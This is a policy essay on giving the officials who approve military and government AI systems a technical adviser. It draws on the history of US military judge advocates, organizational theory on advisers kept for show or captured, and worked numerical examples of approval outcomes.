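# Technical advisers in decisions to deploy advanced AI, and the lessons of military legal advisers

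## The decision, the missing expertise and the proposed adviser

AI systems now help armies pick targets and welfare offices look for fraud. Before such a system is used, someone must formally approve it for a stated purpose. This approval is the deployment decision, and the approving official is the commander, civil servant or executive who signs it and answers for it afterwards. Few approving officials have tested an AI system themselves, and many could not tell from a test report whether a system is fit for the job. One proposed remedy is a technical adviser, an expert in AI systems and their testing whom the official must hear before signing, but who does not make the decision.

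Armed forces have long used advisers of roughly this kind. The law of armed conflict, the international rules on whom and what an army may attack and how, is too complex for most commanders to apply without help, so they have lawyers on their staffs. In the US forces, a lawyer who is also an officer is called a judge advocate. The senior one on a commander's staff, the staff judge advocate, tells the commander what the law allows before the commander gives an order. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, used this arrangement as his model when he suggested in 2021 that commanders have an adviser on AI.

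### From request to signature

Suppose a regional military headquarters wants an AI decision-support system, software that sorts information, ranks options or proposes targets for a human who then decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) trace its spread in *Beyond Targeting*. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the trial went rather badly. By 2022 a team of 20 was using it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every combatant command, a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or a field such as transport, had licenses. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Defense Department's AI chief, counted over 50,000 users in May. The number had passed 100,000 by September, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven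 Smart System*.

The request usually starts with the people who would use the software. In the example, the officers who run targeting write that their analysts cannot keep up with the incoming video and reports, and ask for a tool to rank what matters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe many US units acquiring and trying such systems on their own, which helps invention but makes control harder. It also means that the first document the commander receives comes from someone who wants the request approved.

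The supplier then presents the results of its own tests, and government testers may run more if they have the people. A draft that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would require the department's operational test office to check that such systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. A lawyer reviews the system, and a security official decides whether it may run on a classified network.

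Every test leaves some failures, such as a tool missing one vehicle in ten at night. Somebody has to write them down and accept them on behalf of the people who will live with the consequences. In the example, the commander of the headquarters accepts the risk and signs. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced that June, would require a much more senior signer. For uses such as lethal targeting, an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve in writing, after realistic operational testing and a legal and policy review (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section*). This would make a named senior official responsible, but it would also take the decision away from the officers who know the terrain, and it would not give the signer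 an adviser who can read a test report critically.

### What the signer cannot judge alone

The most likely mistake is to rely on a test done in conditions unlike those where the system will be used. In early trials, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 percent in snow, according to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026). Those figures are for an old version, but a commander who had seen only a summer average would have approved it without knowing how poorly it worked in snow. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe the general problem, which engineers call brittleness. A model's performance can drop quickly outside the conditions of its training data, even where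 a person would think the difference irrelevant. They add that engineers who validate a weapon only in temperate Europe, and keep tuning it there, may make it worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered the tropics well. A commander can think to ask about snow, but only someone with testing experience would raise the differences that look irrelevant.

Maven can check a proposed target against lists of protected sites, including the US military's global No Strike List. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2026 (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that users choose the radius, the data sets and the number of these checks, and that the No Strike List can be out of date. A test result therefore holds only for the configuration tested, which staff can change afterwards.

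The supplier can also change the model or drop out entirely, so an approval given in spring may be for a system that is no longer in use by autumn. A new version may raise the average score but do worse on one class of vehicle, and the screen will look the same. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for a fresh review after a substantial update, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the department was about to move all its classified AI work off the models of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, within weeks.

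Finally, the supplier has kept back where the training data came from, which failures its engineers already know about, and what changed between versions. An official who is not a specialist does not know which of these to ask about, and has little time to ask. Stanley told Congress with some pride that his office can now award certain contracts in as little as 45 days.

A benefits agency that buys a tool to score claims for fraud is in the same position. Suppose the supplier truthfully advertises about 95 percent accuracy. The tool catches 90 of every 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 honest ones. In the supplier's trial, one claim in ten was fraudulent. Out of 100,000 such claims, the tool flags 9,000 fraudulent ones and 4,500 honest ones, so two flags in three are right. In the agency's own caseload, only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. Out of 100,000 of these,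 the tool flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so more than five in six of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Its accuracy is still about 95 percent. The director who signs will answer for the stopped payments, but the sales material may not include the trial's fraud rate, which would have alerted her to the problem.

### Approving a system and approving each use

Approving a system for use is a different decision from approving a strike it suggests, and care in the second cannot make up for carelessness in the first. Just Security cites reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what they could have processed before Maven. Spread evenly, that is one every 86 seconds, though many staff would have worked in parallel. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's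 site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which a partner nation's model proposes a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, the legal officer has thirty of them, and nobody in the room can find out what the score is based on. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

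There is still time to ask questions when deployment is being decided, but advice given then has limits. During the same campaign, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Just Security mentions reporting that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and nobody has publicly blamed an AI error. If the reporting is right, the failure came at the moment of use, and an adviser who had spoken about the software months earlier would not have been there to stop it. That adviser could still have argued for limiting approval to a specific software version, terrain and set of target types, requiring a minimum number of collateral checks, and setting a date on which the approval lapses.

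### Five degrees of standing

How much this helps depends on the adviser's standing, meaning the formal rights that come with the post. Five powers, each stronger than the last, cover most of the possibilities. Suppose the adviser at the headquarters wants two weeks of local trials because all the tests took place in summer on flat ground, while the command's area is mountainous and snowbound for months.

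The weakest power is a right to speak if asked, which most people on a staff already have. An adviser with only this power can voice the objection only if the commander happens to ask.

A duty to consult applies to the official. The commander must hear the adviser before signing, but may then sign immediately without giving a reason.

If the rule also requires written advice to be kept on file, an inspector who investigates a bad strike a year later will find the adviser's dated objection about snow. A commander who knows this has a reason to answer the objection. The record may also tempt the adviser to hedge.

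Concurrence means that approval needs the adviser's agreement unless a named higher official overrides the objection. If the adviser objects, the commander must either run the trials or ask the higher official to overrule the adviser. This causes delay, and the higher official may know even less about the ground.

An adviser with a veto could block a system that had not been through trials, and the commander could not overrule them. The adviser would then be a second decision-maker, and the commander could fairly ask why only one of them is accountable for the result.

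None of the five is much use to an adviser who cannot see the test records, the version history and the supplier's answers. The arrangement can also fail in two ways. One is bypass, where the official decides without the adviser or overrules an objection without properly answering it. The other is capture, where the adviser comes to say what the official wants to hear and the advice is used to justify the decision. Stronger powers make bypass harder but do little against capture, and may even tempt officials to pick a compliant adviser.

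### The lawyer at the map and Work's "advocate"

General Mike Murray, who commanded troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and then headed Army Futures Command, described the staff judge advocate's role in practice in April 2021, in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. When he had to make life-and-death decisions, the lawyer stood at the map with the officers for intelligence, operations and fire support. "The lawyer always got a say," he said. The job is demanding. Cohen (2025), a law review article on Army judge advocates, opens with one whose pager goes off three hours into sleep, after 120 twelve-hour shifts in a row. Among other remedies, Cohen proposes changing the rating chain, the superiors who write the performance report on which promotion depends.

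In Army experiments the year before, AI had helped pass target data to the guns in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes. Murray worried that, at that speed, future commanders would not have even thirty seconds for the discussion at the map.

Work, a former vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made his suggestion the same month, telling an online forum that commanders could use an "artificial intelligence advocate" by their side. *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (USNI News, 2021) reports that he compared the role to that of the staff judge advocates who had served at all levels of command in the war on terror. The advocate would explain the technology, advise on the implications of decisions, including target selection, raise concerns about collateral damage and help keep the mission within humanitarian law.

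His reasons were that commanders need to be familiar with AI but "don't have to be experts", and that he did not want to add another set of required courses to officers' education. According to discussion at the forum, good advisers would be hard to find because the services had no career path for people with these skills, recruits could wait months for a job and longer for a clearance, and many then ended up in posts that did not use their expertise. Another panelist, Harrison Schramm, a Naval Academy graduate, said that in the sea services every route to promotion runs through command, so officers who specialize in giving advice have poor prospects.

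The report of Work's remarks leaves out who would write the advocate's appraisal and whether the advocate could stop anything or even put an objection on file. As reported, the post has at most a right to speak and perhaps a duty to consult. Work also placed it at the moment of use, beside the commander choosing targets, which is where Murray expected time to run out. Two of its tasks, collateral damage and humanitarian law, are already the lawyer's. No lawyer covers the task of judging whether the system is fit for the job, and that task fits better at the deployment decision.

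### Later proposals

Most proposals since 2024 have been for people who help the system work. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) discusses AI in decisions to go to war and the role of "integrators", who stand between developers and political or military users and fit the system into the organization. It illustrates the need for them with the Battle of Midway in 1942. The mathematics of cryptography is mostly robust, the paper argues, but Japanese operators kept reusing a codeword for the island, and American codebreakers worked out the target. The paper recognizes that integrators are in a weak position, because powerful users can overrule them or fire those on outside contracts. It calls for integrators to have recognized standing, contract terms to match, mandatory training for the role and required discussions with users. The required discussions come close to a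 duty to consult. However, an integrator who has spent a year installing a system is badly placed to advise against switching it on.

The same goes for Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's recommendation that the department's AI office pay for data and evaluation support teams at the combatant commands, because the teams' purpose is to augment development and deployment. Work also had the idea of putting an AI development team at every combatant command, as AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported. Technical experts have already worked this way. Stanley credits Maven's success to engineers who sat with the users, and at Transportation Command technical experts built dozens of prototype apps beside the operators during the Iran war, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. So the headquarters in the example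 may well have AI experts on site, but their job is to get the tool running.

Others want expertise at a different point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would involve AI researchers throughout the making of rules and validation standards, well before any one commander signs. The Cove article proposes considering a new legal review whenever the model behind a decision-support system changes, but it leaves questions about the model's data to the legal officer, who would ask them in real time. A lawyer can ask where the data came from, but judging the answer takes technical expertise.

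Just Security compared six Senate bills from May and June 2026 and found them converging on five kinds of safeguard: human judgment, operator competence, testing, monitoring with accountability, and outright bans. The list does not include an adviser whom the signer must hear. Gillibrand's bill comes nearest because it would make a legal and policy review part of the approval, but the required reviewer would address law and policy rather than technical questions.

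## Theory: when an expert inside an organization changes its decisions

Many organizations employ people to keep other staff within a set of rules. Factories have safety officers, government agencies have environmental assessors, and large law firms often have a partner who advises colleagues on conflicts of interest. These compliance staff usually advise and leave the decision to a manager, much as technical advisers do. Some of them change what their organization does and others make no difference. Dickinson (2009), in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, drew on organizational theory to explain why, and then interviewed military lawyers. On this account, compliance staff are most likely to be effective when they work among the operational staff, understand the rules and are committed to them, belong to an independent hierarchy, and can bring rewards or penalties.

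### How each condition works

Advisers who work among the operational staff hear about a plan while it is still rough. Changing it is easy at that stage because nobody has signed a contract or promised results to a superior. They also learn things that nobody writes down. At the headquarters that wants software to rank targets, an adviser who shares an office with the analysts might learn that they ignore the trial version after dark.

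People also bring problems to someone they know. In 2001 and 2002, Chambliss and Wilkins collected accounts from specialists at 32 US law firms for *The Emerging Role of Ethics Advisors, General Counsel, and Other Compliance Specialists*. One had taken the title of ethics partner "just to have something to call myself". The firm had never appointed this partner to anything, but colleagues came for advice anyway. When the partner suggested an ethics committee, the firm's leaders replied that it would only rubber-stamp the partner's views. The partner had a lot of influence for someone with no formal standing. However, Chambliss and Wilkins relied on what participants said about themselves, and they found those participants by recommendation, so their sample was unlikely to include specialists whom everyone ignored.

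An adviser can understand the rules without being committed to them, or the reverse. One who understands test reports but cares little about the outcome can show a commander how to word a request so that a weak system passes review. An adviser who cares but understands little will object to the wrong systems, and the commander will soon stop listening. Lawyers get some of both from a long training and a license that they can lose. A specialist in AI testing has no such license, and the rules are less settled. Directive 3000.09, for example, does not define a "substantial" update. A technical adviser will therefore find this condition harder to meet than a lawyer does.

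In an independent hierarchy, members of the adviser's own profession, rather than the manager whose plans are under review, supervise and appraise the adviser. This mainly gives the adviser more courage to disagree. The Washington Post's *Here's how federal agencies can write more effective regulations* (2019) argued that government economists find it harder to be objective when the people whose proposals they analyze also evaluate their performance. The hierarchy also gives the adviser someone to ask. For example, an adviser with a technical channel, a line to senior members of the same profession outside the commander's chain, can check a supplier's claim that every other customer accepts one missed vehicle in ten.

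Rewards and penalties matter because the approving official often cannot judge an objection on its merits. A commander who cannot follow an argument about training data still understands a two-week delay or a letter to a superior. The adviser does not need the power to reward or penalize, as long as someone who has it will read the file. The stronger forms of standing, from written advice on file to concurrence, work this way. The usual reward is protection, because a commander can later point to a clearance on file as evidence that the decision was careful. But any clearance gives that protection, however poor the advice behind it, so a lenient adviser is at least as useful to the commander as a strict one.

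US bank regulators have a similar list for the quantitative models that banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" from people with expertise, independence, and enough organizational standing and influence. It also calls for involving them from a model's development onward, but does not list working among the staff as a requirement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators issued this version in April 2026 and that it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

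### Close to the work or independent of it

Working among the staff is in tension with belonging to a separate hierarchy. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 32 people who analyze US agencies' decisions, half of them specialists in cost-benefit analysis and half in environmental impact assessment. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. The more independent analysts were more likely to challenge their agency's preferred decision, but they also joined the process later, and Shapiro thinks their independence may limit their long-term effect on the agency's culture.

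Staff who expect a challenge have a reason to finish their proposal before showing it to the challenger. At the headquarters, an adviser from a separate testing office might first see the targeting tool when the contract is ready and the analysts have been using a trial version for a month. An adviser who sat with the analysts could have asked for winter test data at the start. But that adviser may also have helped write the request, and would then have to tell friends that a project they had worked on together is not good enough.

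The analysts clearly preferred independence. Their preference is some evidence, since they had felt both pressures, but they were judging their own influence, and few professionals would ask for less autonomy. The Washington Post's remark about economists came from a 2016 book by Shapiro that also used 16 economists and 16 environmental assessors, so the two are probably the same evidence.

An organization can ease the conflict by having advisers work beside the analysts every day while a senior specialist elsewhere writes their performance reports. This does not remove the problem, because advisers still depend on the analysts' goodwill for information, and an appraiser who never sees their work may have little to go on except paperwork.

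Some pressures lie outside the organization's control. The Regulatory Review's *Better Policy Analysis Makes for a Better World* (2016) agrees that independence is often crucial to whether analysts make a difference. It adds that analysts find it harder to be heard on more politically prominent issues, and that a law can prevent analysis from having an influence by prescribing the solution or leaving too little time. An adviser in a department that wants to field AI quickly could face all of these pressures at once.

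### Posts created for show

An organization can gain from having an adviser even if the adviser changes nothing. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations take on many of their offices and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them. A company without a safety department looks negligent to courts and insurers, whether or not the department would have made anyone safer. One of their examples, close to a technical adviser, is the economist a company employs to produce forecasts. The forecasts reassure investors and customers, even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they decided rationally.

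Following a rule literally would often interfere with the practical demands of the work, so the organization keeps the office and lets the work go on much as before. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers hand the matter to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. The organization tracks procedures instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats but not how many it cures. Similarly, a headquarters could check whether somebody had reviewed the targeting tool without checking whether the tool works in snow.

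Such an organization depends on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. An inspection would call that assumption into question, so organizations inspect as little as they can, and often only as a formality. This can happen without anyone being cynical. An adviser in a decoupled post may work hard and write careful reports that change no decision.

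Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate learned too little. Some AI systems' results are easy to judge and others' are hard. If a tool misses vehicles that everyone knows are on the test range, the failure is obvious. When a benefits agency's fraud tool flags honest people, some of them will give up without appealing, and the agency may never learn of the mistake, so an adviser kept for show could last much longer there.

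Their article makes an argument with examples and ends by proposing studies that could test it. Research on AI companies has since found something similar. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) and other later work use the same term, decoupling, for a gap between stated policy and daily practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of AI ethics workers in technology companies, found that they had to rely on personal influence, often at high personal risk, because the formal structure gave them little support. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* notes that the gap can also start lower in the organization, when people have poorly defined roles and too few resources. A rule that created a technical adviser but left the duties vague could produce a post for show even if everyone at the top was sincere.

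Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Ethical oversight stayed in place on paper but lost authority as the pressure to release products grew, partly because reviewers had less time and less power to escalate concerns. All four companies faced heavy competition, so the comparison cannot show that competition was the cause. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) points out that most research of this kind covers commercial technology companies, where profit is a plausible explanation. Armies and benefits agencies have no profit motive, but this probably does not protect them much, since Meyer and Rowan took many of their examples from schools, hospitals and government.

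Meyer and Rowan, however, took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society badly, and they thought that binding people to act in good faith might make an organization more effective in the long run. If a headquarters appointed an adviser for show, the adviser would still read test reports, and some officers might start to ask what was in them.

### Not asked, overruled or captured

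Advice can fail in three ways: the official never asks the adviser, the official overrules an objection without really answering it, or the adviser is captured. The first two are forms of bypass. Overruling an adviser is not always a failure, because advisers are sometimes wrong and the official is responsible for the result.

Suppose 100 systems come up for approval and 20 are unfit for their purpose. An independent adviser objects to 16 of the unfit systems and, by mistake, to 8 of the 80 fit ones. If the official follows every objection, he or she approves 76 systems, of which 4 are unfit (5.3 percent). A captured adviser has the same doubts but voices only half of them, objecting to 8 unfit systems and 4 fit ones. The official then approves 88 systems, of which 12 are unfit (13.6 percent).

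Bypassing the adviser can do the same damage. If the official asks the independent adviser about only a random half of the systems, or asks about all of them and overrules a random half of the objections, the result is again 88 systems in use and 12 unfit, but the file contains different information.

| Case | Systems in use | Unfit | On file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser, always asked and followed | 76 | 4 | 76 clearances, 24 objections followed |
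| Not asked about half the systems | 88 | 12 | 38 clearances, 12 objections followed, no advice on 50 systems |
| Half the objections overruled | 88 | 12 | 76 clearances, 12 objections followed, 12 overruled |
| Captured adviser | 88 | 12 | 88 clearances, 12 objections followed |

An inspector who reads the file can find the 50 systems with no advice or the 12 overruled objections, but cannot detect capture from it, because the captured adviser's clearances read the same as the independent adviser's. The two advisers' objections are also right equally often, two times in three (16 of 24 for the independent adviser and 8 of 12 for the captured one). A captured adviser who withheld only the weakest objections would be right in a larger share of objections than the independent one, and would delay fewer projects.

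### When a clearance makes things worse

The captured adviser stops 8 of the 20 unfit systems, but can still leave an official worse off if the official then checks less. A commander who cannot read a test report can check in other ways, such as running local trials or asking units that already use the tool. Suppose these checks catch 60 percent of unfit systems. Without an adviser, the commander would approve 8 of the 20. With the captured adviser and the same checks, 12 unfit systems are cleared and about 5 of them go into use. But if the commander drops these checks because the adviser has cleared the systems, all 12 go into use.

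The commander need not drop the checks completely for this to happen. Let *c* be the share of unfit systems that the checks catch when there is no adviser, and *r* the share they catch after a clearance. The commander does worse with the captured adviser when

12(1 − *r*) > 20(1 − *c*), which is the same as *r* < (5*c* − 2)/3.

If the commander's own checks caught 60 percent of unfit systems before the post existed (*c* = 60 percent), a captured adviser leaves the commander worse off once those checks catch less than one third. If *c* is below 40 percent, a captured adviser cannot do net harm, however far the checks fall. Even a commander with no means of checking gains, because the captured adviser cuts the number of unfit systems in use from 20 to 12. With an independent adviser, relaxing the checks does net harm when *r* < 5*c* − 4, which is possible only if *c* is above 80 percent. A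 captured adviser is therefore most dangerous in an organization that was already checking fairly well.

The calculation assumes that the checks catch the systems the adviser missed as often as they catch any others. If the adviser's review and the local trial both take place in summer, both will miss a tool that fails in snow, and the second check will add less than calculated.

Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence gives a reason to expect people to relax somewhat, since repeating a specialist's work implies doubt about the specialist. How much they relax in practice has to be measured in experiments on advice. The official could check how reliable the clearances are by having someone else retest a sample of cleared systems. If ten were chosen at random and the retests were always accurate, they would reveal at least one unfit system about 79 percent of the time with the captured adviser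 and 44 percent of the time with the independent one. Ten retests could therefore raise suspicion about the adviser but not confirm it, and a headquarters that approves only a few systems a year would need a long time to gather even that much evidence.

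## How military lawyers gained their place and their independence

The Continental Army got its first Judge Advocate, a young Boston lawyer named William Tudor, 26 days after George Washington took command in July 1775. Tudor handled courts-martial while Washington tried to bring order to a raw force. About 5,000 judge advocates now serve on active duty, at almost every level of command, according to *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer by a former military appeals judge and three retired judge advocates. That is roughly one for every 260 service members. But the lawyer's place at the map, which General Murray described, is only a few decades old, and most of the steps toward it followed a war or a scandal.

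### Two centuries of courts-martial

Military lawyers continued to work mainly on discipline for a long time. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, writes that judge advocates under Joseph Holt, the Judge Advocate General in the Civil War, prosecuted the people accused of conspiring to kill Lincoln. After the Second World War, military lawyers worked on the trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo. In 1950 Congress gave all the services a single criminal code, the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

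That code gave lawyers formal rights over courts-martial that no statute gives them over operations such as air strikes. Article 6 put the technical channel into law by letting a staff judge advocate communicate directly with the lawyer at a higher headquarters or with the Judge Advocate General. Article 34 requires a commander to get the staff judge advocate's advice before sending a soldier to a general court-martial, the most serious kind. Congress later strengthened this rule, and the commander now cannot go ahead unless the lawyer advises in writing that there is probable cause.

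There are good reasons for the difference. A court-martial has a file, it can wait a few weeks, and the lawyer's question has an answer in law. A strike often has none of these. A deployment decision is more like a court-martial in the first two respects, because there are test records to read and the commander can usually wait. Advising on courts-martial, the oldest part of the lawyer's job, may therefore be a better model for a technical adviser than advising in the operations room.

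### My Lai and the program of 1974

In Vietnam, lawyers mostly tried cases, settled claims and helped soldiers with personal legal matters. They also taught the law of war, but the deputy commander of US forces there found that the teaching "tended to be abstract and academic". *Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys* (DiMeglio, 2013) repeats the remark in explaining why the military later rebuilt its program.

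On March 16, 1968, soldiers of an American infantry company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai. The Army later counted 347 dead, and the memorial at the site lists 504. Officers reported a victory, with 128 enemy killed and three weapons captured. The public learned what had happened only in November 1969, from journalists. The Army then appointed Lieutenant General William Peers to lead an inquiry, which reported in March 1970 that officers up to division level had concealed the killings and that the soldiers had received too little training in the law of war.

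Better classes would probably not have stopped the men who fired, since soldiers don't need to be taught that they may not shoot infants. A lawyer who read the division's reports might have asked why 128 fighters had only three weapons, but reading battle reports was not yet part of a lawyer's job.

The Defense Department set up its law of war program in November 1974, more than six and a half years after the My Lai massacre. The program made each service responsible for training its troops and for reporting and investigating suspected violations. Baker and colleagues trace the program to My Lai and add that it came to include a legal review of new weapons and methods of warfare. This review is the closest thing in the lawyers' history to advice on a deployment decision, because the lawyer sees the weapon before anyone uses it. However, the reviewer judges only whether the weapon is lawful,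 so a targeting tool that fails in snow could pass.

### Article 82

Meanwhile governments were negotiating additions to the Geneva Conventions, and in June 1977 they adopted Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states. Article 82 obliges states to have lawyers "available, when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on the rules and on what to teach the troops. Explaining the purpose during the negotiations, a Red Cross delegate said that many violations came from ignorance of the rules, and that experts thought commanders would apply them better with lawyers beside them.

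In *Organization for Battle* (1981), the Army lawyer Norsworthy pointed out that international law had never before required a commander to have a legal adviser. The duties were not completely new to American judge advocates, but they would have to perform them more actively and with more and better-prepared instructors. He urged the services to find the people and money before the United States ratified the treaty.

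The United States signed Protocol I in December 1977 but never ratified it. In January 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that he would not seek its consent to the treaty, mainly because of the status it gave to irregular fighters. The United States nevertheless accepts Article 82. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, notes that the Defense Department's Law of War Manual confirms this.

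Article 82 gives the adviser very little standing. Each state chooses the "appropriate level" of command, and the phrase "when necessary" gives further discretion. A commander has no duty to call on the adviser or respond to the advice, so Article 82 falls below a duty to consult on the scale from a right to speak to a veto.

The treaty's firmest requirement on legal advisers is that governments make them available, which means recruiting and training them. Work's forum in 2021 heard that good AI advisers were hard to find, so a similar duty to supply them would be useful. US policy now goes further than the treaty. DiMeglio quotes a Defense Department directive that requires "qualified legal advisers at all levels of command" for planning and carrying out operations.

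### Grenada, the Gulf and the brigade in Iraq

American forces invaded Grenada on October 25, 1983, after a few days of secret planning. The lawyers who went with them had to advise on prisoners, on islanders' claims for damaged property and on weapons that soldiers wanted to take home. The usual training in courts-martial helped little. Army lawyers began to call the new specialty "operational law", and in 1988 the Army set up the Center for Law and Military Operations to collect what its lawyers had learned on each deployment.

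Under the Army's later definition, DiMeglio reports, operational law covers the law of war and every other part of military law that affects an operation. The lawyer writes the legal parts of plans and orders, helps draft the rules of engagement (the commander's instructions on when troops may use force) and advises on targets and detainees.

DiMeglio stresses that the lawyer must take part while the staff is still working out a plan. Legal problems are not always obvious, and somebody who knows both the law and the unit has to find them. Organizational theory would predict the same about working among the staff, but DiMeglio trained the lawyers. He chaired the international and operational law department at the Army's law school at the time, so he had an interest in showing that the training worked.

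By the Gulf War of 1991, lawyers were working with the officers who drew up the target lists for the air campaign. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that legal considerations had affected decisions at every level. The lawyers did not prevent the worst mistake of the air campaign, the American bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad on February 13, which killed hundreds of civilians. The planners had listed the bunker as a command post and did not know that families were sheltering there. A lawyer who accepted their description would have found no legal objection to the strike.

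According to Dinstein, armies usually placed lawyers at division level or above, but they increasingly post them to brigades and even to smaller units that operate alone. Starting in 2004, during the Iraq war, the US Army reorganized around self-contained brigades and gave each one its own legal section. FAS's *Army Lawyers Face "Legal Intensity of Military Operations"* reported that a 2012 Army manual described assigning lawyers directly to fighting units as "commonplace".

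DiMeglio uses an imagined case to show what the job had become. A lawyer has just arrived with a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Late at night, a battalion commander telephones from another base. He is watching by drone as three men dig beside a road. Insurgents bury bombs there at night, but farmers also dig irrigation ditches at night to avoid the insurgents. Civilian cars keep passing, and the men will probably leave within minutes. The commander can hit the men with artillery and wants to know if that is lawful. DiMeglio thinks the lawyer could reasonably advise either way on these facts. Local knowledge would help more than a law book, which is a large part of the argument for having a lawyer at the brigade.

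### What the non-interference clause protects

As their work grew more important, military lawyers clashed with civilian officials over who controlled them. Each service has both a Judge Advocate General and a General Counsel, a civilian lawyer appointed by the president. In 2003 the Air Force's civilian leaders moved to put its Judge Advocate General under its General Counsel. JURIST's *Pulling Rank* (2008), a commentary that strongly favors the military lawyers, lists this among several attempts by the Bush administration to politicize them, along with an effort to "virtually disband" the Air Force's corps. Senior military lawyers were also opposing the administration over the interrogation of detainees.

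Congress responded on October 28, 2004, with the non-interference clause. The Navy version in the U.S. Code forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the service's leaders, or with the ability of judge advocates with military units to give such advice to their commanders. The Army version was still in force in May 2026. Baker and colleagues note similar protection for the senior lawyers of the Air Force and the Marine Corps, and for the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

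The ban gives a brigade lawyer the same protection as a general in the Pentagon, and it applies to everyone in the department from the brigade commander up. It does not apply to White House staff, who are not the department's officers or employees.

The clause is also easy to get around. Congress did not define interference or attach a penalty. A commander who never calls the lawyer has not obviously interfered with the lawyer's advice, so the clause does nothing about bypass. It may do little about capture either, because a commander can give a lawyer a lukewarm performance report without altering any legal opinion. JURIST's most recent example, which came after the clause became law, was an effort by the Defense Department's General Counsel to gain a say in the promotion of all judge advocates. That would have given him influence over every judge advocate's career while leaving them formally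 free to advise.

Other rules protect the head of the profession. The Secretary of the Army must choose the Judge Advocate General from officers recommended by a selection board, which makes it harder to install a favorite. Rank also matters. West quotes a defense official who said that when Judge Advocates General held two stars, they sat "against the wall" at high-level meetings instead of at the table, and that some meetings admitted only officers with three or four stars.

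In 2008 Congress raised the post to three stars for this reason. It dropped the three-star requirement in its defense act for 2017 as part of a general effort to cut the number of generals, though the officers kept the rank in practice until 2025. That year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Army's and the Air Force's Judge Advocates General. Congress has since required the department to tell lawmakers the reason for any such removal within five days after it takes effect, which lets them object but does not stop the removal.

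A rule for technical advisers could copy the clause, but it would protect them less than it protects lawyers. Judge advocates already had licenses, a corps and a head of profession to appeal to when Congress added the clause. A lone AI specialist with the same legal protection could complain only to the people who had interfered.

### "JAGs advise; commanders decide"

Military lawyers, or judge advocates (JAGs), describe their role as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues add that the commander decides among the *lawful* options, a condition people often leave out. A lawyer's finding that a strike would be illegal is supposed to end the matter, even though the lawyer cannot issue an order.

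They also separate what the law requires from what they call legal policy, which is prudent advice about choosing between lawful options. A technical adviser's advice would almost all be of the second kind. No law forbids a commander to use a tool that misses one vehicle in ten at night, so if the adviser objects, the commander can reply that accepting risk is a commander's job. Somebody would have to set limits in advance, such as a maximum error rate in local conditions, and make them binding on the commander to give a technical objection the force of a legal one.

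The commander is responsible for the result whatever the lawyer advised, but the advice can affect the commander's position at a war crimes trial. Dinstein maintains that a commander who rejects the adviser's advice faces a heavier punishment, while one who relied in good faith on advice that was not manifestly wrong should escape conviction, because a war crime requires intent. He also thinks an adviser who wrongly dismissed doubts about a target could be charged as an accomplice. Cohen thinks judge advocates are unlikely to face legal liability.

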